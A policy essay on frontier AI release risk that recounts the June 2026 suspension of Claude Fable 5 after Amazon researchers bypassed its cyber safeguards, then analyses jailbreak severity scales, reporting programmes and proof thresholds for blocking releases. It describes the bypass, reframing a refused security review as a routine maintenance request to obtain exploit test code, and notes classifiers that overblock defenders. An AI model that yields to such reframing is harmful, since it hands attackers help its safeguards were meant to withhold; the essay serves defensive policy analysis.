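Blocking a model's release prevents harm until an open-weight model matches it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in hacking, and that figure is the better guide to a decision about Heron.

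Heron's post-AI marginal risk was $12 million a year, or $1 million a month. Blocking Heron would therefore prevent about $3 million of harm with a three-month lag and $6 to $7 million with the longer lag. The official can compare these amounts with what hospitals and security firms would lose by not having Heron during the same period. If another company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards after a month, the block would prevent only about $1 million of harm.

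These are averages from past releases, so an open-weight developer might match a particular ability sooner or later than the average suggests. The lag could also grow if closed models stayed off the market, because some open-weight developers may learn from the closed models' outputs. An open-weight model that matches a closed model's test score also does not immediately give every attacker a convenient tool.

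The lag before an open-weight equivalent appears is worth more if defenders use it. If vetted security teams spent six months using Heron to find and fix flaws in hospital software, fewer flaws would remain when the lag ended, and the fixes would keep preventing harm after that. Six months is less useful against a new pathogen if the defence requires factories, vaccines or new laws.

The calculation is different when the model awaiting release is open-weight. A closed model of equal ability gives an attacker a poor substitute, because its developer can monitor and ban users, though Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that those safeguards work. Withholding the weights therefore hinders attackers until another developer publishes equally capable ones, which might take only weeks if several are close behind. If the model is more capable than every other model, open or closed, no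 equivalent exists, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive pre-release testing for such cases.

### Repairing the rule

One fix is to hold the baseline at a date such as 2023. If each new model can do everything the last could and slightly more, the second model in the 8 percent example would be 16.6 percent above the fixed baseline and would fail the 10 percent rule. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Once available models are far above the baseline, the rule would also block new models that add almost nothing to what is already available. Testing also gets harder, because few people now work without AI.

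A fixed baseline also misses some of the risk that accumulates across models. If ten models with different strengths each add 8 percent to the 2023 risk when tested alone, all ten pass, no matter how dangerous they are when used together.

A cumulative risk budget would limit the total risk instead. If a regulator allowed the risk to double, nine releases that each raised it by 8 percent would use almost the whole budget, since 1.08^9 is just under 2, and the tenth would have to wait. The regulator could make room by having older hosted models withdrawn or by showing that defences had improved. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so it would use up its share for as long as it remained useful to attackers. *CENTRY* proposes a risk budget with limits for each component of a single AI system, which is a much easier problem than dividing a budget among competing companies. Giving out shares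 in order of release would reward the companies that moved fastest. The regulator would also need a credible estimate of the total risk, and present methods can barely provide one for a few scenarios.

Reporting both baselines takes much less work, and a company can start without waiting for anyone else. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which one they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. For Heron, the company would report $38 million and $12 million. The official could infer from a large gap that much of the problem lies in models already on the market, so blocking Heron would do little about it. However, a company could publish both numbers and release the model anyway.

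Applying one rule to all developers addresses overdetermination, because no company can then excuse its model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that escaped the rule. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a voluntary version, in which developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information for others to compare. This would stop standards from falling only if "baseline" meant something stricter than the weakest safeguards on the market. A better model is the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a developer cannot justify a system by citing a competitor's poor record.

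Anthropic has adopted a limited commitment of this kind. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay its own models until it can. A highly capable model is one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The commitment lapses if one such competitor cannot make that case, which is why Anthropic also wants governments to oversee all the relevant developers. A national regulator could oversee companies that sell in its market, but it could not stop a developer abroad from publishing weights. For open-weight models, it would still have only the months before an equivalent appeared.

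## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a widely used model, went off the market for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over whether it gave attackers help they could not already get elsewhere. Amazon researchers had got past some of its safeguards. US officials treated this as a national security risk, while Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce the same results. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, and much of the officials' side comes from anonymous remarks to reporters.

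### The release on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

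The case for releasing Fable therefore depended on its new safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower ones. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

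Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier fight over military use of Claude that ended with the government labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Citing the Washington Post, it also reports that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

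Even so, Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, has given the fullest outside account of Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

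By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then made a request that programmers routinely make when maintaining software, and Fable helped. They took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

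On June 12, Anthropic said the technique had identified a small number of minor flaws that were already known. On June 30, it added that in one case Fable had written code showing how a flaw could be exploited. This code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris described, because a common way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw. The same code can help a defender check a repair or help an attacker break into an unrepaired system.

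The finding showed that Fable would do something its classifiers were supposed to block. Neither account suggests that Fable found an unknown flaw in widely used software or broke into a real system. The finding also did not refute Anthropic's main claim about the safeguards, since the company had said only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

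It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

The two sides describe the next day differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to act and had not previously said it considered Fable a threat. Officials told Politico that they had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them and that export controls were a last resort. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which summarises Politico's account, lists Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those on the calls.

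Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on these calls that the bypass was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and his colleagues spoke to officials after the government had said it would impose the controls (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If so, the company had little chance to change the decision. But officials say Amodei could have avoided the controls by agreeing to fix the problem.

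The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and both models were offline by 10 pm. The order barred access only for foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

### The legal order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order applied to all foreign nationals, and the letter identified no such use of the models.

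The main legal doubt is whether answering a prompt counts as exporting the model. The user sees an answer but not the weights or source code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train an imitation, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. In response, the essay argues that the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

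The government's position has some support among lawyers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they are meant to control. On June 23, a legal technology company challenged the order in court.

The order was poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak, since on paper it would have let American citizens keep using the same bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users had looser safeguards by design. This suggests that officials were worried about more than Amazon's finding. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that they acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White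 House never raised this suspicion during their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

### The case for acting first

Officials could start from Anthropic's own statements that the underlying model's hacking skills were too dangerous for the public and that safeguards made Fable acceptable. Outsiders got past one of those safeguards within days. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, nobody could be sure how much of the model's ability it exposed to attackers.

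This also let officials answer the objection that weaker models could do the same. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. Even if a bypass gets only trivial help from an ordinary model, it might get much more from a far more capable one.

The warning also came from a credible source. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem, although it also builds competing models. Because Fable was a hosted service, Anthropic could restore access after a suspension. Officials could therefore expect a short suspension to do limited damage if the concern proved unfounded.

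Much of the officials' case concerned the company's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A senior official blamed the company's reaction for the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

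Amodei had argued for giving the government this kind of power. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes a post from earlier that month in which he wrote that officials should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, including in cybersecurity. But he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. Amazon's report came from a third party, but it described one technique and did not assess the model's overall risk.

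### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow, the flaws were simple and other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is strong because testers get past nearly every model's safeguards.

Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order did not explain the security concern. This matters less for the jailbreak, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding and Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The complaint is stronger if officials were also relying on suspicions about China, since Anthropic could not answer evidence it had never seen.

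CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security specialists sided with Anthropic, arguing that other models could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris, who also signed, says the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what security specialists can already do with AI than of what Amazon found. Her own view deserves more weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

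Moussouris objected even to repairing the model. Defenders need help finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove Fable's ability to provide this help without making the model worse for defence.

Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the order, told CyberScoop that restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but only under a transparent process with consistent standards. He also questioned whether hostility toward Anthropic had influenced the decision.

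### Could other models do the same?

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and Amazon, and tested other models on the same flaws. It reported that many weaker models found them too, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. It listed eight such models, including its small Haiku 4.5.

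Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight Chinese model, so no US order could take it away from attackers. If Anthropic's results are right, withdrawing Fable did not deprive anyone of the help described in Amazon's report. The open letter made the same claim. However, Anthropic's post did not give the prompts or the number of attempts, which outsiders would need to repeat the tests. The post also did not say whether Anthropic had told the other models where to look. Finding a flaw is much easier for a model that is given the few lines containing it than for one that must search a whole program.

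Even a perfect match would have settled only part of the dispute. Haiku could write the exploit, so the task was too easy to show what Fable could do that weaker models could not. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Anthropic's tests support this for Amazon's examples, but not necessarily for harder ones.

A better test would have used the bypass to have Fable 5 try to exploit software flaws that Mythos 5 could exploit and Opus 4.8 could not. If Fable 5 had failed, the bypass would have added little danger. If it had done as well as Mythos 5, the officials would have been right to worry, however trivial Amazon's examples were. Anthropic did not report such a comparison.

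### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks over the weekend of June 13. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, and the controls were still in place.

The government first eased its restrictions on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission covered a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable remained restricted, so the version with looser safeguards returned first, presumably because officials trusted its users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had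 addressed the jailbreak concerns.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. If 1 percent of attempts got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the protection also depends on how little those answers reveal and whether Anthropic notices repeated attempts. The 99 percent figure applies only to the reported technique, and a new one might work much more often.

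The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Before the change, Fable's safeguards had activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Moussouris was therefore wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. After the models returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while the bugs remain.

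Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is notable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of this assessment, not CAISI's methods or results. Even safeguards that are strong overall can also have a specific weakness.

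Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. In a letter described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and address them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. The reported terms did not require safeguards that nobody could bypass, although earlier press accounts had said officials wanted them. Many security experts considered such safeguards impossible.

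Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing and provide computing power for government research. It opened a programme for researchers to report suspected jailbreaks, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

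### What was still unknown on June 12

On June 18 four members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the decision, including who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The table combines some of these questions with the technical ones that Amazon's report left open. The estimates of which questions a day's work could have answered assume that the government, Amazon and Anthropic would have cooperated.

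| Unknown or disputed on June 12 | Could a day have settled it? |
|---|---|
| Did the exploit code work? | Yes, by running it on an isolated copy of the software |
| Could other models produce the same results? | Yes, by giving several models the same tasks and hints |
| Could people without Amazon's expertise repeat the bypass? | Largely, by asking a few programmers to try it with ordinary accounts |
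| Did it give access to abilities that weaker models lacked? | Partly; testers could have tried a few harder flaws, but a reliable answer would take longer |
| Did it work for other tasks that Fable was meant to block? | Partly; a day would cover only a sample |
| Had anyone already misused it? | Partly, by searching Anthropic's logs |
| Had a China-linked group gained access? | Perhaps not, but officials could have told Anthropic what they suspected |
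| Would Anthropic fix the problem? | Yes, by making a written request and asking for a written answer |
| Could a repair work without blocking too many honest users? | No; Anthropic first had to build the classifier and test it |
| Does using a hosted model count as an export? | No; that is a question for the courts |

The logs could have been especially useful because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic was keeping customer data for 30 days, so the company should still have had records of nearly everything users had asked. Requests like the ones in Amazon's report would have been hard to tell apart from ordinary programming, and a careful attacker might have escaped notice. But investigators could have started with accounts where Fable had first refused a request and then helped with the same code.

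## Scales for grading how serious a jailbreak is

When Anthropic and US officials argued over the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, they had no common measure of severity. Anthropic wrote afterwards that without one, developers could not agree which findings to fix first, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It pointed to software security, where companies have long rated flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

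Better engineering is unlikely to remove the need for such a scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how easily someone could find a way past the guardrails or how much they would gain from it, so a severity scale has to measure those things separately.

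0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scale, rates a technique partly by how many models and vendors it affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it. It does not consider what attackers could already do. For example, a technique that made ten models explain a textbook attack would get a high mark for reach, although no attacker would be better off.

### How the draft scale works

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026. It covers only hacking, and the scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes.

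| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or other public tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different targets or techniques |
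| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the recipe to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the recipe | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scorer rates capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0 (Informational). Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level: CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

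The scorer may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because the developer cannot quickly fix the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

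*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output helps someone with a given level of hacking skill, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist a week to reproduce, but then saves a professional hacker a month of work, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

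Wrong answers reduce capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find the two. Scorers therefore have to check whether the answers are correct. *JADES* (2025) proposes automating this by breaking a harmful question into weighted parts and grading the answer to each. When its developers re-graded five known attacks, one attack's success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 93 to 69 percent.

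### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, logging software built into a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic uses it to show that the same model behaviour can get very different scores at different times.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

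The 2021 case also shows why the scale needs to let graders raise a jailbreak's level. A technique that works on only one flaw gets zero for breadth, which would lower its total even if that flaw exposed much of the internet.

A CJS score needs a date because capability gain tends to fall as public tools improve, while discoverability jumps when someone posts the jailbreak instructions. The score also describes only what the jailbreak adds. An attacker can still use Log4Shell to do great damage to a company that never installed the fix, but does not need a jailbroken model to do it.

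Anthropic applies a similar test when deciding what Fable should refuse. It designs its classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to allow many of the searches that those models could do. So when a competitor releases a better model, some of Fable's jailbreaks become less severe, and Anthropic no longer wants to block some of the behaviour they unlock. The baseline moves here too, with the same risk that developers will use each release to justify the next.

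### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

The table gives illustrative ratings on this scale for the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June. One column shows the ratings if Anthropic's test results are correct, and the other shows them if no other available tool could have done what Fable did.

| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | If the capability was new |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero; weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | High, though perhaps not the maximum if the flaws were minor |
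| Breadth | Not scored | Middling; the request worked on several flaws in different code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling; the prompt was ordinary, but people had to turn the output into scripts |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Disputable |
| **Level** | **CJS-0** | **Above CJS-0, perhaps by several levels** |

Both columns cover the same work by Amazon's researchers and differ only in the assumption about other tools. That assumption determines whether the remaining axes count.

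The exact size of the capability gain matters less than whether there is any. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4, and the finding scored 2 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability. With a capability gain of 4 the total would be 13, and with a gain of 1 it would be 10. With a gain of 0, the other nine points would not count and the total would be 0. An official who thought Fable was slightly better than the alternatives and one who thought it was far better would therefore give the finding fairly similar scores, while Anthropic, which saw no gain, would put it at the bottom of the scale.

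The scale would at least have told both sides in June what to argue about, even without the missing comparison on harder flaws.

Another reason discoverability is hard to rate here is that the evidence supports both low and high scores. Amazon reported the technique privately, which points to a low score. But the researchers used a request that programmers make routinely, and a comment quoted by Willison (2026) attributes the technique's success to the prompts being "defensive requests". Anyone maintaining software might have typed something similar without intending a jailbreak, so a careful scorer could also justify the maximum score.

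### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These look much like capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft. Unlike that draft, the Forum's system does not appear to grade discoverability separately, although the Forum may treat it as part of ease of deployment.

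Leaving discoverability out of a scale would make scores more stable, because a jailbreak's rating would not change when someone posted it online. It would also remove the axis that honest scorers seem most likely to disagree on. But a secret technique and one circulating on social media could then get the same rating, so developers would need another way to decide which to fix first.

The Forum can also reach more developers than Anthropic can alone. Its members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners. In August, AI Frontiers had urged other developers to join the work on a shared scale and extend it to other catastrophic risks.

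### Lessons from CVSS

CVSS has given software companies a common language, but it has worked badly as a rule for what to fix. For years the US government used its basic scores to set deadlines for federal agencies to repair flaws, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced that rule with a decision framework called SSVC. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Resilient Cyber's author is a long-standing critic of CVSS and helped found a competing AI scale, but the government's change of policy suggests the criticism was right.

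The main mistake was to treat severity as risk, because attackers may never exploit a severe flaw. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

Anthropic's draft partly avoids this mistake, because it accounts for how easily attackers could find and use the jailbreak. None of its four axes covers whether anyone is using it, though Anthropic gives active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Developers of hosted models could take actual use into account, because their logs may show how often customers have tried a known technique.

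The scale also leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same prompt might make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing and make an agent with access to a company's servers delete the company's backups. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust the scores for their own systems, and that most won't do so, as happened with CVSS.

The scores are ordinal, so adding them is mathematically problematic. A 3 is worse than a 2, but by an unknown amount. Addition makes sense if each extra point multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. If that factor were 3, a jailbreak with three more points would be 27 times as serious. This would fit Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit" and explain the rule about zero, since zero capability gain multiplied by anything is still zero. But one step in discoverability would have to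 matter as much as one step in capability gain, and there is no evidence that it does.

Adding the four scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. On the simplified scale from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that gives expert-level help but takes a specialist months to find might score 4, 2, 2 and 0. One that gives slight help but is widely shared online might score 1, 2, 1 and 4, which also adds up to 8. An official deciding on a release should probably worry more about the first, while engineers deciding what to fix immediately might reasonably start with the second. Publishing the four scores alongside the level would show both groups the difference.

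Scorers may also disagree about the same jailbreak. *JADES* matched human graders 98.5 percent of the time on a set of 400 prompts and responses, so agreement is possible on whether a jailbreak succeeded. Agreeing on severity is harder, because scorers must also judge what attackers already have and how soon they would find the technique. Before anyone relies on the CJS scale, several independent teams should separately score the same reports and publish how often their scores differ by a level or more.

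### Who reports jailbreaks and who scores them

The terms for outsiders reporting a jailbreak depend on the developer and the subject. In August 2026 AI Frontiers found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

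Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, run through the bug-reporting company HackerOne, does not pay for findings but is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

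Some bug bounty programmes run early enough to affect a release. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed. Developers also exchange findings privately, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks.

The developer usually scores a jailbreak report, often against criteria that the researcher cannot see. Gleave complains that even when developers listen to FAR.AI, they dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. AI Frontiers adds that one developer might barely care about a jailbreak that another considers top severity.

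Developers have reasons to give jailbreaks low severity scores. A successful universal jailbreak undermines their claim that their safeguards are strong, and a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a high score brings them credit and sometimes money. Developers need some say over when a repair is released, because a rushed one can block many honest users, but they need not be the only judges of severity.

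The rule that nobody may lower a CJS score gives limited protection, because whoever sets the four scores can still choose a generous baseline and enter zero for capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

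For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the reporting of software flaws since 1988. It would score each jailbreak, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long fixes took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

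### From a score to a decision

No scale yet links a score to a release decision. Anthropic proposes to base its response to a jailbreak on the jailbreak's severity. For the most severe class, it would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It has not named a level at which it would delay a launch or withdraw a model.

The same level could justify different release decisions. If testers find a CJS-3 jailbreak in a hosted model two days before launch, and engineers can fix it in a week, a short delay is enough. For an open-weight model, the same finding is a much stronger reason not to publish, because no fix would reach the downloaded copies. The scale also rates one jailbreak at a time, but a release decision depends on all the jailbreaks that attackers might find, including those that nobody has reported. A model may have no CJS-3 findings because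 it is well protected or because its developer made reporting difficult.

SSVC shows one way to link a jailbreak's severity to a decision, because it takes the user through a decision tree instead of producing a single number. In a version for jailbreaks, users could answer whether the model is already public, whether its developer can repair it, and whether attackers are using the technique. Each set of answers would lead to a specific action.

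*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have government agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Those levels would rate how dangerous a model is, while a CJS score rates a jailbreak. A regulator could combine them, for example by barring the launch of any model in the top hazard level while a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above remained unfixed. It would still need to justify choosing CJS-3 over CJS-2 or CJS-4, and that choice depends on how much harm it would accept from wrongly releasing a model and how much from wrongly blocking one.

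## Burden of proof, standard of proof and the threshold for blocking

Whoever sets the score at which a jailbreak blocks a launch must trade off false blocks, which stop models that would have done no serious harm, against false releases, which let out models that do serious harm. Courts face a similar trade-off between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and they manage it with the burden of proof and the standard of proof.

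The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so a jury that is still unsure has to acquit. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government in effect disagreed about both. Once somebody had got past a safeguard, officials acted as if Anthropic had to show that Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic thought the government should first show that the bypass gave attackers something new.

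### The legal ladder

American law has several standards of proof, each stricter than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the probabilities for the strictest three come from scholars.

| Standard | Typical use | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | No agreed figure, but well below 50% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | No agreed figure |
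| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to hospital against their will | About 75–80% |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | About 90–95% |

The same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but he lost a civil lawsuit over the killing. Courts have avoided putting an official number on reasonable doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*.

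### Deriving a threshold for blocking

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, meaning that its release would cause serious harm that a block would prevent. Let *B* be the cost of a false block and *H* the cost of a false release. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *pH*. An official who wants the lower expected cost should block when

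*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

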